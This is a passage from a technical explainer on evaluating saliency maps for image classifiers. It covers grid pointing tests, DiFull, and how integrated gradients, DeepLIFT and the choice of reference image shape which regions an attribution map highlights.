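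The same ambiguity arises with Brocki and Chung's black squares, which a network could recognise by their dark interior or by their straight border. In the second case, a map with a bright outline and an empty middle would be accurate. Multiplying by the image leaves the middle empty in both cases, so the map doesn't show which feature the network used. To find out, one could fill the square with another colour and keep its border, or keep the black and soften the border, and see which change alters the prediction.

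## Is a stray highlight the map's fault or the model's?

A stray highlight is the model's fault if the classifier relies on that region, and the map's fault if it doesn't. In an ordinary photograph we usually can't tell which, because nobody knows what the classifier relies on. Researchers have therefore built test images that restrict where the evidence can be.

### The grid pointing game

The grid pointing game (GridPG), which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2021, joins photographs of different classes into one large image. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, used two-by-two grids. They included only photographs that the classifier had identified with at least 99% confidence, and no class appeared twice in a grid. For the class shown in cell $i$, they made a map of the whole grid and calculated

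$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{q \in C_i} \max(a_q, 0)}{\sum_{q} \max(a_q, 0)}$$

The score is the positive attribution in the correct cell divided by the positive attribution in the whole grid. Here $a_q$ is the attribution of pixel $q$, $\max(a_q, 0)$ replaces negative values with zero, $C_i$ is the set of pixels in cell $i$, and $n$ is the number of cells along each side of the grid. A perfect map scores 100%, and a map that spreads its attribution evenly scores $1/n^2$, which is 25% for a two-by-two grid.

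The game doesn't require hand-drawn boxes or penalise a map for highlighting an object's surroundings. If a classifier recognises boats by the water, highlighting the water counts as correct because it lies in the boat's cell.

However, the game assumes that the other cells contain no evidence for the class. The 99% threshold is meant to ensure this but can't guarantee it. A photograph with a logit of 12 for teapot and 5 for dog gets a probability of 99.9% for teapot, even if something in it raises the dog logit.

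Rao and colleagues show a grid with two breeds of dog in opposite corners. The network classified each photograph correctly when shown alone. In the grid, covering parts of either dog changed the score for the first dog's breed, because the two breeds share simple features. The network applies its classification layers at many positions and pools the results into one logit per class, so any cell can contribute. A map that highlights the second dog therefore loses points even though it correctly shows what affected the score.

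The gains Gairola and colleagues got with binary cross-entropy suggest that a low score can also come from a component shared by all the logits.

### Cutting the connections between cells

Rao and colleagues removed the ambiguity by changing the network so that some regions could not affect a given score. Their test, DiFull, passes each photograph in a grid through the convolutional layers separately and gives each cell its own classification layers. The score for a cell then depends only on that cell, so any attribution elsewhere must be wrong. They also put two photographs of the same class in opposite corners, which exposes methods that highlight everything resembling the class, whether or not it affects the score.

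Blanking out the other cells would not give the same guarantee, because a blank patch can still influence the network through its shape and position (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*). Cutting the connections removes that influence too.

Plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all scored almost perfectly on DiFull. Grad-CAM did not, because it gives each filter a single weight for the whole image. It therefore brightened the filter's responses in both corners and highlighted both photographs of the same class. RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records the score, also put attribution in cells that could not affect the class score. A pixel in one of these cells gets credit whenever it shares a mask with pixels that do affect the score.

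The gradient cannot highlight a cell that is disconnected from the chosen logit. By the chain rule, the derivative of a logit with respect to a pixel is a sum over all the paths through the network that connect them, so if there is no path, the derivative is exactly zero. Gradient times input multiplies this zero by the pixel value, and integrated gradients adds up zeros between the reference input and the image, so neither can highlight a disconnected cell either.

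In an ordinary network, if a plain gradient map highlights another object, the class score is sensitive to small changes in that object's pixels. If the dog map is bright on a teapot, for example, a tiny change to the teapot's pixels does change the dog logit. That effect may still be irrelevant to the prediction, or it may disappear under larger pixel changes. In those cases the map shows the derivative correctly, but it is a mistake to read it as an explanation of the decision.

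A method can score well on DiFull and still have serious flaws. Guided backpropagation also passes, because it sends its signal only along existing connections, even though its maps barely depend on the class. DiFull also doesn't show whether the highlights inside the right cell are correct. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) therefore count DiFull among the tests that provide only partial ground truth in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*.

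### Why pixel maps score so badly on grids

The same methods did much worse on connected grids. Rao and colleagues made 2,000 maps per method for VGG11 and ResNet18, two networks trained on ImageNet. They computed maps for the input pixels, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer. They also smoothed the maps of two methods by replacing each value with a weighted average of its neighbours.

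| Method | Input pixels | Last convolutional layer | Input pixels after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Near chance | Slightly concentrated in the right cell on VGG11, evenly spread on ResNet18 | Not tested |
| Gradient times input | Near chance | About as good as Grad-CAM | Much better on VGG11, no consistent gain on ResNet18 |
| Integrated gradients | Near chance | About as good as Grad-CAM | Much better on both networks |

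Gradient times input and integrated gradients were still poor at the middle layer. Grad-CAM usually looks better than they do because people apply it at the last convolutional layer, where it explains only the final steps of the computation. When Rao and colleagues compared the methods at that layer, the gap almost vanished. At that layer of ResNet18, the plain gradient is the same at every position because the next step averages over all positions.

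Part of the problem at the pixels comes from the grid score, which ignores negative attribution. Suppose the positive attributions add up to 9 in each of the four cells, while the negative ones add up to −5 in the dog's cell and −9 in each of the others. The dog's cell then contributes a net 4 to the dog logit and the others contribute nothing, which is the ideal result. But the grid score is 9/36, or 25%, the same as for an even spread.

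Smoothing lets neighbouring positive and negative values cancel before the score discards the negative ones. With a 257-pixel smoothing window, slightly wider than a cell, integrated gradients at the input of VGG11 scored higher than Grad-CAM at the last layer. On DiFull, smoothing slightly lowered the score of integrated gradients because it spreads some attribution across cell borders.

Smoothing also made the pixel maps and Grad-CAM agree more closely about which grids were difficult. On VGG11, the rank correlation between their scores rose from 0.34 to 0.80 with a window of 129 pixels, and on ResNet18 it rose from 0.18 to 0.63. The unsmoothed pixel maps must therefore have contained information about the right cell that the noise had hidden. But agreement with Grad-CAM doesn't prove that the smoothed maps are faithful, because Grad-CAM failed DiFull.

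Smoothing did not improve gradient times input on ResNet18, and Rao and colleagues suspected that batch normalisation was the cause. This step, which VGG11 lacks, centres the values entering a layer around zero. The sign of each contribution then becomes almost random, and much of the information about whether it supports the class moves into the layer's constants, which gradient times input leaves out. When they tested a VGG11 with batch normalisation, smoothing no longer helped consistently. A network's design can thus change how many stray highlights a method produces, even on the same task.

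The extended study found the same trends in VGG19, ResNet152 and three other architectures. It also tested LRP, which did well at every depth with a rule that passes only positive contributions back through the convolutional layers. Rao and colleagues note that this rule suits a score that counts only positive attribution, and that results varied greatly with the weight given to positive contributions.

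This result seems to conflict with Sixt and colleagues' finding that positive-only LRP gives nearly the same map for every class. The grid probably makes the task easier. This version of LRP keeps the signs in the classification layers and has already assigned most of the relevance to a cell before it applies the positive-only rule, and small filters can't move that relevance far.

### Comparing the most and the least likely class

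Grids are unlike the photographs a classifier normally processes. Rebuffi and colleagues instead used ordinary photographs with VGG16 and compared the map for the most probable class with the map for the least probable one. In one example, the correct label was "fence", but the network ranked "Cardigan Welsh corgi" first and "black widow spider" last. If the spider map highlights the dog as strongly as the corgi map does, that highlight can't explain why the network ranked "corgi" first.

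Rebuffi and colleagues treated a correlation of zero as ideal. Of the methods they tested, a version of excitation backpropagation that contrasts classes came closest.

The correct correlation between two class maps is not always zero. Suppose a fence adds 4 to the dog logit and subtracts 8 from the teapot logit. A faithful teapot map has to mark the fence, even though the picture contains no teapot. If the maps keep their signs, the fence is positive for "dog" and negative for "teapot", which pushes the correlation below zero. If the maps show only magnitude, the fence is bright in both, which pushes the correlation up.

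A correlation near 1 between the signed maps for two classes is a strong reason to distrust the saliency method, but negatively correlated maps may describe the model correctly. With absolute values, even a high correlation is ambiguous, because a region can matter to both classes in opposite directions. The result also depends on which classes are compared. CASE uses the two most probable classes, which makes the test harder.

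Rebuffi and colleagues also tried to make maps depend more on the class. Before computing a map, they updated the network's weights with one small training step towards the chosen class. This moved the correlation closer to zero for nearly all methods. The resulting map describes a slightly altered network, so a highlight that disappears may still have been correct for the original.

### Localization figures from 2026

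*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the backward pass as a game between two players and tests older methods alongside new ones. Its main test uses 565 photographs from 50 ImageNet classes, with a mask marking the exact pixels of each object. Three measures describe how well a map fits the mask:

- **Attribution inside:** the share of all attribution, ignoring signs, that lies on the object.
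- **Pointing game:** the share of photographs in which the brightest pixel lies on the object.
- **Top 1,000:** the share of the 1,000 brightest pixels that lie on the object.

The table gives results for two convolutional networks and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. Integrated gradients used a black image as its reference, and SmoothGrad averaged gradients over 50 noisy copies of each image.

| Network | Method | Attribution inside | Pointing game | Top 1,000 |
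|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Gradient | 52.2% | 73.8% | 68.8% |
| VGG-16 | Integrated gradients | 55.0% | 77.0% | 70.6% |
| VGG-16 | SmoothGrad | 53.3% | 78.2% | 72.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Gradient | 48.1% | 55.6% | 56.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated gradients | 51.0% | 63.5% | 60.0% |
| ResNet-50 | SmoothGrad | 54.9% | 78.9% | 73.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | Gradient | 41.1% | 36.1% | 38.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | Integrated gradients | 45.8% | 51.3% | 49.8% |
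| ViT-B/16 | SmoothGrad | 51.7% | 70.6% | 67.5% |

The chance level for these percentages is the share of the picture that the object fills, because an evenly spread map would put that share of its attribution on the object. This level varies between photographs, unlike the 25% chance level for grid scores. The networks can still be compared with one another because they all received the same photographs.

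The transformer's gradient maps matched the object masks worst. Their brightest pixel lay outside the object in almost two thirds of the photographs. Averaging the maps over noisy copies of each photograph raised the pointing score from 36.1% to 70.6%, so many of these stray highlights were probably unstable details of the gradient rather than evidence that the model consistently relied on the background.

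Integrated gradients improved every figure in the table, but the gain carried over only partly to photographs from another dataset, PASCAL VOC. There, the share of the transformer's attribution inside the object was 29.5% with the plain gradient and 29.2% with integrated gradients, while the pointing score rose from 36.0% to 38.8%.

Better localization did not always mean a better account of the model. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM beat the plain gradient on all three localization measures, with 66.4%, 87.3% and 85.0%. *Playing the Network Backward* also reports the class logit as pixels were replaced with the image's mean value, starting with the brightest in each map. A lower logit is better in this test, and over the first 20% of pixels it averaged 6.15 for Grad-CAM and 5.91 for the gradient. Grad-CAM did better when patches of 39 by 39 pixels were replaced until none was left, with 4.34 against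 5.03. Its maps are coarse, so they can find important areas but can't identify single pixels within them.

### Checking one suspicious highlight

Average scores say little about a particular highlight in a particular photograph. To investigate one, we can change the highlighted region and measure what the classifier does:

1. **Record the scores.** Write down the chosen class's logit and probability, and the logit of its closest rival.
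2. **Make a tiny change.** For a plain gradient map, the logit should change by about the derivative times the change in each pixel, added up over the region. If it doesn't, even for smaller changes, there is an error in the map or in the way it was computed.
3. **Replace the region.** Try several fillings, such as the image's mean colour and a piece of another photograph, and record the scores again.
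4. **Replace a control region.** Use a dark part of the map with the same size and shape. Yang and colleagues warn that replaced pixels make an image unlike the training data. If the scores fall as much for the control, the damage itself may be responsible.
5. **Repeat for another class.** Make its map from the original photograph and compare its logits before and after each change. The closest rival is the most useful choice, followed by an unrelated class.

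The logit and the probability can move independently, so they need to be checked separately. When the probability is near 100%, even a large effect can barely change it. With only two classes, if the chosen class's logit lead over the other falls from 10 to 7, its probability falls only from 99.995% to 99.91%. The logit lead is therefore a better measure for confident predictions.

The table shows how to read the result of replacing the region, assuming that the control had little effect.

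| Chosen class's logit | Its probability | Rival's logit | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Falls less, stays or rises | The region supports the chosen class over its rival |
| Falls | Stays | Falls equally | The region supports both classes and doesn't separate them |
| Falls | Rises | Falls more | The region supports the rival more strongly |
| Stays | Changes | Changes | The region affects the decision through the rival |
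| Stays | Stays | Stays | The region's present content has no visible effect |

In the first case the highlight is correct, wherever it lies. A highlight on the water beside a boat shows that the model uses water to identify boats, and hiding the highlight would not change that. The remedy would be to change the model or its training data, for example by adding photographs of boats on land.

The fence behind the dog and the cat is an example of the second case. The map is correct about the logit but misleading about the choice between the two animals. An unrelated class, such as teapot, helps test whether the fence affects the classification at all. If removing the fence lowers the teapot logit as much as the other two, the fence may belong to a shared component, and checking the remaining classes would settle this. If the teapot logit rises, the fence helps the classifier rule out teapots.

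Erasing the cat lowers the dog logit by 2 and the cat logit by 3, so "dog" becomes more probable. Anyone who looked only at the dog logit would wrongly conclude that the cat had helped the classifier choose "dog".

If the chosen class's logit stays the same but its probability changes, the rival class's map is more informative, because the region may raise or lower the rival's score without contributing to the chosen class.

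If removing the highlighted content doesn't change the score, the map may still be right about the effect of tiny changes to those pixels. In BlockMNIST's null block, for example, new pen strokes could affect the score even though the lines already there do not. In a guided backpropagation map, the highlight may just be a copy of the image's edges.

A photograph may also contain the same evidence twice, such as two identical watermarks, either of which is enough to bring the score to its maximum. Erasing one then has no effect, even though the classifier relies on watermarks. Erasing both at once would reveal this reliance, so it is worth trying before concluding that the map is wrong.

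## What does a fixed reference image remove?

A fixed reference image removes highlights from pixels that have the same value in the reference and the photograph. Anything else that affects the class score can stay highlighted, including objects of other classes. A method with a reference divides the difference between the two images' class scores among the pixels, whereas a plain gradient measures the slope of the class score at a single image.

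### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients (IG), the best-known method of this kind. Imagine fading the reference $x'$ gradually into the actual image $x$, so that each pixel moves in a straight line from its reference value to its actual value. IG averages the pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies it by the pixel's total change:

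$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the image. In practice a sum replaces the integral:

1. Choose a class and a reference.
2. Make $m$ blends of the two images, evenly spaced from almost pure reference to the full image.
3. Compute the gradient of the class score for each blend.
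4. Average the $m$ gradients pixel by pixel.
5. Multiply each average by $x_i - x'_i$.
6. Add up all the attributions and compare the total with the difference between the two scores. If they don't match closely, use more blends.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 blends usually bring the total within 5%. The check in step 6 relies on completeness:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = S_c(x) - S_c(x')$$

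This follows from the chain rule. At every point on the path, the score changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's gradient times the rate at which that pixel changes. Adding up these rates from start to finish gives the total change in the score.

For example, suppose a feature $x$ raises the score until $x$ reaches 1 and has no effect after that, so $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, although the feature has raised the score from 0 to 1. With 0 as the reference, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the change of 2 in $x$ gives the correct attribution of 1. Approximating the average with five blends of the reference and the input gives an attribution of 0.8, and using fifty gives 0.96.

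Real networks level off in the same way. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, faded photographs in from a reference and plotted the output of Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier. The score for the correct class rose early and then barely changed. A plain gradient map can therefore be dark on the object, which makes weak effects elsewhere look important. IG restores the object's attribution, so highlights elsewhere may look fainter even if their attributions haven't shrunk.

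### DeepLIFT compares layer by layer

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, make the same kind of comparison inside the network. Their method, DeepLIFT, runs both the reference and the image forward and stores two activations for every unit. The one produced by the reference is the unit's reference activation $t^0$. DeepLIFT then explains the difference $\Delta t = t - t^0$ by the differences in the units that feed it:

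$$\sum_i C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \Delta t$$

Each $C$ is the contribution of one input. This is completeness applied to every unit as well as to the final score.

In the backward pass, linear layers use their ordinary weights. At a ReLU, the simplest version of DeepLIFT replaces the derivative with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. In the example above, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 1/2, while the derivative at $x = 2$ is 0. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, so multiplying the ratio by the change of 2 in $x$ gives 1, the same result as IG.

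DeepLIFT needs one backward pass instead of dozens, but its ratios depend on how the network splits its computation into layers. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that compute the same function but receive different DeepLIFT attributions. IG gives both networks the same map because it uses only derivatives of the whole function.

The averaging in IG doesn't always matter. Shrikumar and colleagues tested several methods on MNIST with a black reference. They used each method to find the pixels that supported an image's own digit more than a target digit, erased those pixels, up to 20% of the image, and measured how far the scores shifted towards the target. A version of DeepLIFT that treats positive and negative contributions separately did best. IG did about as well as gradient times input, which suggests that few features had levelled off in that network.

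### What the photograph and the reference have in common

Gradient times input also has a reference, although none appears in its formula. Cui and Fan (2026) show in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* that it is IG with a single step and an all-zero reference. With $m = 1$, the only blend is the image itself, and with $x' = 0$, the last factor is $x_i$. If the value 0 stands for black, the implicit reference is a black image. Sarpong and Commey argue that every additive attribution method needs a reference, stated or not.

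In the earlier example of the dog, the cat and the fence, $S_{\text{dog}} = 4u + 2v + 4e$ and all three regions equal 1. The score is linear, so the gradient is the same all along the path, and each region's attribution is its weight times its change from the reference.

| Reference (dog, cat, fence) | Dog region | Cat region | Fence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black: (0, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
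| Fence only: (0, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Cat and fence: (0, 1, 1) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The fence-only reference already scores 4 for "dog", which leaves 6 of the 10 to explain. The fence loses its highlight because it doesn't change along the path, but the highlight on the cat remains. To remove it, the reference would have to contain the same cat in the same place, and no fixed image can do that for every photograph. Even a reference with a fence helps little if its fence is slightly further left, because the two images then differ along both sets of posts.

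A fence can also be dark in the map even if the classifier uses fences. The map $(4, 2, 0)$ correctly explains the difference between two pictures that both have a fence, so it doesn't show how the fence affects the classifier.

In a nonlinear network, the reference can also move attribution between the remaining regions. Suppose the classifier adds $u \cdot e$ to the dog score, which is one extra point when both the dog and the fence are present. IG splits that point equally between the dog and the fence with a black reference, but assigns all of it to the dog with the fence-only reference.

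The same matching can remove feature leakage. In the earlier example with ten numbers, the gradient was equally large at five positions, although only one held the signal. With an all-zero reference, the other four positions are 0 in both inputs, so IG assigns them 0 and assigns the whole score of 2 to the signal. But the null block in BlockMNIST contains white lines, which differ from a black reference, and this may be why Shah and colleagues still found highlights in that block with IG.

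### A component shared by every class

IG is linear in the score it explains: the map for a sum of two functions is the sum of their maps. If we add the same function $g$ to every logit, we get

$$\text{IG}_i(S_c + g) = \text{IG}_i(S_c) + \text{IG}_i(g)$$

The term $\text{IG}_i(g)$ appears in the map of every class. It is zero at a pixel only if the pixel has the same value in both images or the derivative of $g$ with respect to that pixel averages to zero along the path. The shared component leaves the map unchanged only if one of these conditions holds at every pixel.

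IG therefore doesn't remove the $5v$ we added to both scores earlier. The dog map is $(4, 7, 4)$ with a black reference and $(4, 7, 0)$ with the fence-only reference, so the cat is the brightest region in both.

Even if $g$ has the same value at the image and at the reference, it can still change the map. For example, $g = 5v - 5e$ is 0 for both the photograph and a black image. With this $g$, the dog score stays at 10 and completeness still holds, but the map becomes $(4, 7, -1)$. The two parts of $g$ cancel in the sum but remain visible in the map.

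Explaining the probability instead of the logit avoids this problem, because softmax cancels $g$ at every point on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues defined IG for outputs between 0 and 1. Shrikumar and colleagues prefer logits because attributions for a probability must sum to its change from the reference, which they consider too small. Their example is a classifier with the single logit $y = x_1 + x_2$ and an all-zero reference, for which the probability is 0.5. If $x_1 = 50$ and $x_2 = 0$, the probability rises to almost 1 and $x_1$ gets an attribution of 0.5. If both inputs are 100, each gets only 0.25, although each adds twice as much to the logit as $x_1$ did in the first case. For softmax networks, they suggest keeping the logits and subtracting each pixel's average contribution over all classes, which is a form of class contrast.

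### When zero is not black

The all-zero reference of gradient times input is a black image only if the software stores black as 0. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, tested what happens otherwise. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the constants in the first layer to compensate:

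$$b_2 = b_1 - w^T m$$

Here $w$ holds a unit's weights and $m$ is the shift, in this case −1 at every pixel. The second network has the same weights and gives the same prediction for every digit, so its accuracy is also 98.3%.

The plain gradient maps of the two networks were identical. Gradient times input gave different maps, and so did IG with an all-zero reference, because 0 is black for the first network and white for the second. IG gave identical maps when the reference was an image filled with the darkest value in the dataset.

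In the dog example, subtracting 1 from each input makes the photograph $(0, 0, 0)$ and black $(-1, -1, -1)$. The dog score becomes $4(u + 1) + 2(v + 1) + 4(e + 1)$, which is still 10. Gradient times input now gives a blank map, but IG with black as the reference still gives $(4, 2, 4)$.

Kindermans and colleagues then made the black reference fail too. They added a checkerboard pattern to every image, again adjusted the constants, and found the checkerboard in the IG maps. They also calculated a pattern that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit, limiting its values to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit remained visible.

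These results are consistent with IG calculating correctly. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) describes affine scale invariance, which means that attributions stay the same if we shift or stretch the image and the reference together and adapt the model to match. For example, a model converted from Fahrenheit to Celsius gives the same attributions for the same two temperatures. In the checkerboard experiment, every image contains the checkerboard, so the equivalent of a black reference is the checkerboard on its own. Subtracting it leaves only the digit. A uniformly dark reference lacks the pattern, so IG correctly includes the pattern as a difference between the two images.

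The warning still matters in practice, because a viewer who sees only the finished map can't tell which reference the image was compared with. It is safer to choose the reference as a picture and then preprocess it in the same way as the photographs. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data, which would undo a constant shift, but they caution that this would not handle every transformation.

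### Black, white, grey, noise or other photographs

If the reference is a single colour, IG gives zero attribution to pixels of that colour, just as multiplying by the image hid dark regions. The simplest example is a classifier that gives every pixel a weight of 1. The table shows the attributions of a black, a grey and a white pixel.

| Reference | Black pixel (0) | Grey pixel (0.5) | White pixel (1) |
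|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| White | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Mean colour, here 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One noise image: 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average over many noise images | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

A black reference image gives bright regions larger attributions, whether or not they belong to the object. Sturmfels and colleagues show IG maps in which the black parts of a killer whale stay dark and the green background of a goldfinch lights up. With a white reference image, white regions disappear from the map and black regions get the largest attributions.

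A **mean colour** reference removes highlights from regions of average brightness and keeps them on very dark and very bright ones. The average of a dataset may also be unlike anything in it. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) raises this concern about weather and climate models, where the mean state may never occur, so a model trained on real states may respond to it unpredictably.

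With **noise** as the reference, hardly any pixel matches it exactly, so no colour disappears entirely from the map. But the size of each difference is partly random, which can put specks on a plain sky. Sundararajan and colleagues accept noise as a reference but note that black may show edges more cleanly. Averaging the maps from many noise images removes the specks.

**Expected gradients** extends this averaging to real images. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, define it as the average of IG over references from the dataset $D$:

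$$\text{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)} \left[ (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \right]$$

Each sample uses one random image and one random point on the path, so it requires only one gradient computation. The attributions sum to the photograph's score minus the average score of the dataset's images. Regions that resemble the rest of the dataset therefore tend to lose more attribution than unusual ones.

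Whether averaging solves the blind spot, as Erion and colleagues say it does, depends on the classifier. For a linear score, expected gradients is the weight times the pixel's distance from the dataset mean, so the grey pixel in the table still gets 0. The method helps if the network detects a particular colour, as with the score $-|x - 0.5|$, which is highest for grey. With a grey reference, a grey pixel gets 0. Averaged over references spread evenly between black and white, it gets 0.25.

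Sturmfels and colleagues give an example in which dataset images work well as references. They changed the top left corner of every MNIST image so that its brightness encoded the digit, from black for 0 to white for 9. The trained network relied on the corner, which they confirmed by removing it from the test images. Expected gradients correctly highlighted the corner, even though it lies outside the digit. With a black reference, the corner would not have been highlighted in images of 0, where it is also black.

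Numerical tests do not settle which reference is best. On synthetic data, Erion and colleagues found that expected gradients beat IG on 17 of 18 measures, usually by a small margin. On one measure, expected gradients scored 3.73, IG 3.67, and plain gradients 0.10, so using any reference mattered far more than which one. All 18 measures use the same data, so they are not 18 independent tests.

Sturmfels and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked pixels in 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured how far the score fell. References drawn from the training images or from uniform noise did better than most others. When they instead replaced a box around the map's centre of mass, all the references did about equally well, and only slightly better than a random map. They did not name a best reference, but the choice can matter a lot. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*,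 changing the reference nearly doubled IG's score on one ImageNet test.

### A reference from the opposite class

Another option is to take the reference from images that lack what the classifier is trained to detect. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (Vu, Vo and colleagues, 2025) does this for pathology slides, which are very large microscope images of tissue. The classifiers divide a slide into patches, use a pretrained network to turn each patch into a list of features, and combine these into one diagnosis. For a slide with a tumour, the reference consists of patch features sampled from 30 slides without one. Healthy tissue should then largely cancel out, so that tumour tissue stands out.

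They considered the usual references unsuitable because an all-zero feature vector may resemble no real tissue, the dataset mean leans towards the more common class, and randomly chosen patches may come from the same class as the slide.

In the dog example, using a picture with a cat and a fence as an opposite-class reference reduced the dog map to $(4, 0, 0)$. This worked only because the cat and the fence were in the same places as in the photograph. If the reference cat sits on a patch of grass to the left, the cat in the photograph stays highlighted, and the grass may be highlighted too, because the reference has a cat there and the photograph doesn't. Sundararajan and colleagues warn against this kind of artifact and recommend a reference without any signal of its own.

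To test their maps, Vu and colleagues started with patches from the opposite class and replaced them with the slide's own patches in order of attribution. They recorded how soon the classifier reached the correct diagnosis, and a higher score means it did so sooner. CLAM is a widely used classifier for such slides.

| Method | Breast cancer metastases, CLAM | Breast cancer metastases, simpler network | Squamous cell lung cancer, CLAM |
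|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, no reference | 0.893 | 0.961 | 0.396 |
| IG, opposite-class reference | 0.891 | 0.962 | 0.396 |
| Contrastive IG, same reference | 0.950 | 0.965 | 0.603 |

IG with the opposite-class reference did no better than the plain gradient. The improvement came with contrastive IG, which uses the same reference but explains a different quantity, the squared distance between the slide's logits and the reference's logits:

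$$\left\| S(x) - S(x') \right\|^2$$

This distance includes all the logits, so it is not specific to one class, and a component shared by all the logits can still contribute to it. Vu and colleagues report no scores for IG with a zero, mean or random reference, so their results do not show whether the opposite-class reference is better than those.

### Must the reference give a neutral output?

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that has a score near zero and contains no signal. If the reference's score is near zero, the attributions add up to almost the whole score of the image, so a viewer can read the map without thinking about the reference. A low score alone is not enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero. If that photograph were the reference, the microscope would leave traces in the map.

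Researchers still use the rule. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark that tests explanations on molecules, justifies its all-zero reference by noting that all 14 of its networks detect no pattern in it.

Cui and Fan argue that it is incorrect to require a reference image to score near zero. They point out that DETR, a network that outputs a box and class scores for each object it finds in a photograph, produces boxes and scores even for a completely black image. They think the problem goes unnoticed in ordinary classifiers because softmax pushes most outputs close to zero anyway. They would allow any image as the reference, choose it by its content alone, and read the map as an explanation of the difference between the outputs for the input and the reference.

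One proposed check is to measure the gap between the sum of the attributions and the difference in output between the image and the reference. This is a useful check of the arithmetic, but it can't help anyone choose between references, because completeness makes the gap small for any reference if there are enough steps.

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) defines the reference as a prediction that gives every class the same probability, rather than as a fixed image. The method starts from the photograph, changes it in small steps that bring the class probabilities closer to equal, and adds up the gradients along the way. The final image therefore differs from photograph to photograph. It may also fall short of equal probabilities, in which case the attributions explain the difference from the image actually reached.

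FRInGe scored higher than IG on a test of whether the size of the attributions matches changes in the network's confidence, with 0.60 against 0.44 on ResNet-18 and 0.76 against 0.67 on Inception v3. This doesn't prove that a neutral output makes a better reference, because FRInGe also keeps the changes to the image smooth, and versions without this smoothing scored lower.

The dog example shows that a neutral prediction isn't enough to choose a reference. A black image gives the logits 0 and 0, and the fence alone gives 4 and 4. With only these two classes, both references give "dog" and "cat" a probability of 50%, but the dog map is $(4, 2, 4)$ with the black image and $(4, 2, 0)$ with the fence. Equal probabilities require equal logits but don't determine their shared value, so a neutral prediction doesn't ensure that the reference removes a shared component either.

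Neutrality does make it easier to compare two classes. With either of these references, the dog map sums to 1 more than the cat map, which matches the lead of "dog" over "cat" in the photograph. The reference with the cat and the fence gives logits of 6 for "dog" and 7 for "cat". With that reference, the dog map sums to 2 more than the cat map, because the difference includes both the lead of 1 for "cat" in the reference and the lead of 1 for "dog" in the photograph.

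## What changes when the reference is a blurred copy of the image?

With a blurred copy as the reference, IG removes highlights from smooth areas of any colour and tends to move them onto edges and texture. Unlike a fixed reference, the blurred copy is made from the photograph itself, so it keeps the colours and the layout, including the positions of the cat and the fence. It loses the fine detail, so IG's highlights show what that detail adds to the class score.

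Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, used blurring to delete part of an image. They searched for the smallest region whose deletion sharply lowers the probability of a class, and compared three kinds of deletion: a constant colour, random noise and a Gaussian blur. A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, and $\sigma$, measured in pixels, sets the width of the average. They used a maximum $\sigma$ of 10, which blurs a photograph heavily. Constant colours and noise can create sharp contrasts that confuse a network more easily than a blur can. In one photograph containing a pole, the search with a constant colour produced unnatural shapes in the sky instead of deleting the pole.

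### Image minus blur

With a blurred reference, the difference by which IG multiplies the average gradients is a map of fine detail. Take a row of six pixels, dark on the left and bright on the right, and blur it by averaging each pixel with its two neighbours, repeating the end values beyond the row. Suppose the classifier simply adds up the pixel values, so that every pixel has a weight of 1:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
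|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blurred copy | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution, blurred reference | 0 | 0 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Attribution, black reference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Changing the reference from black to a blurred copy moves the attribution from the whole bright region to the two pixels at the step, even though this classifier responds to total brightness and not to steps. The image and its blurred copy both score 3, so the attributions sum to zero, as completeness requires. A map of absolute values would hide this cancellation and show a bright edge.

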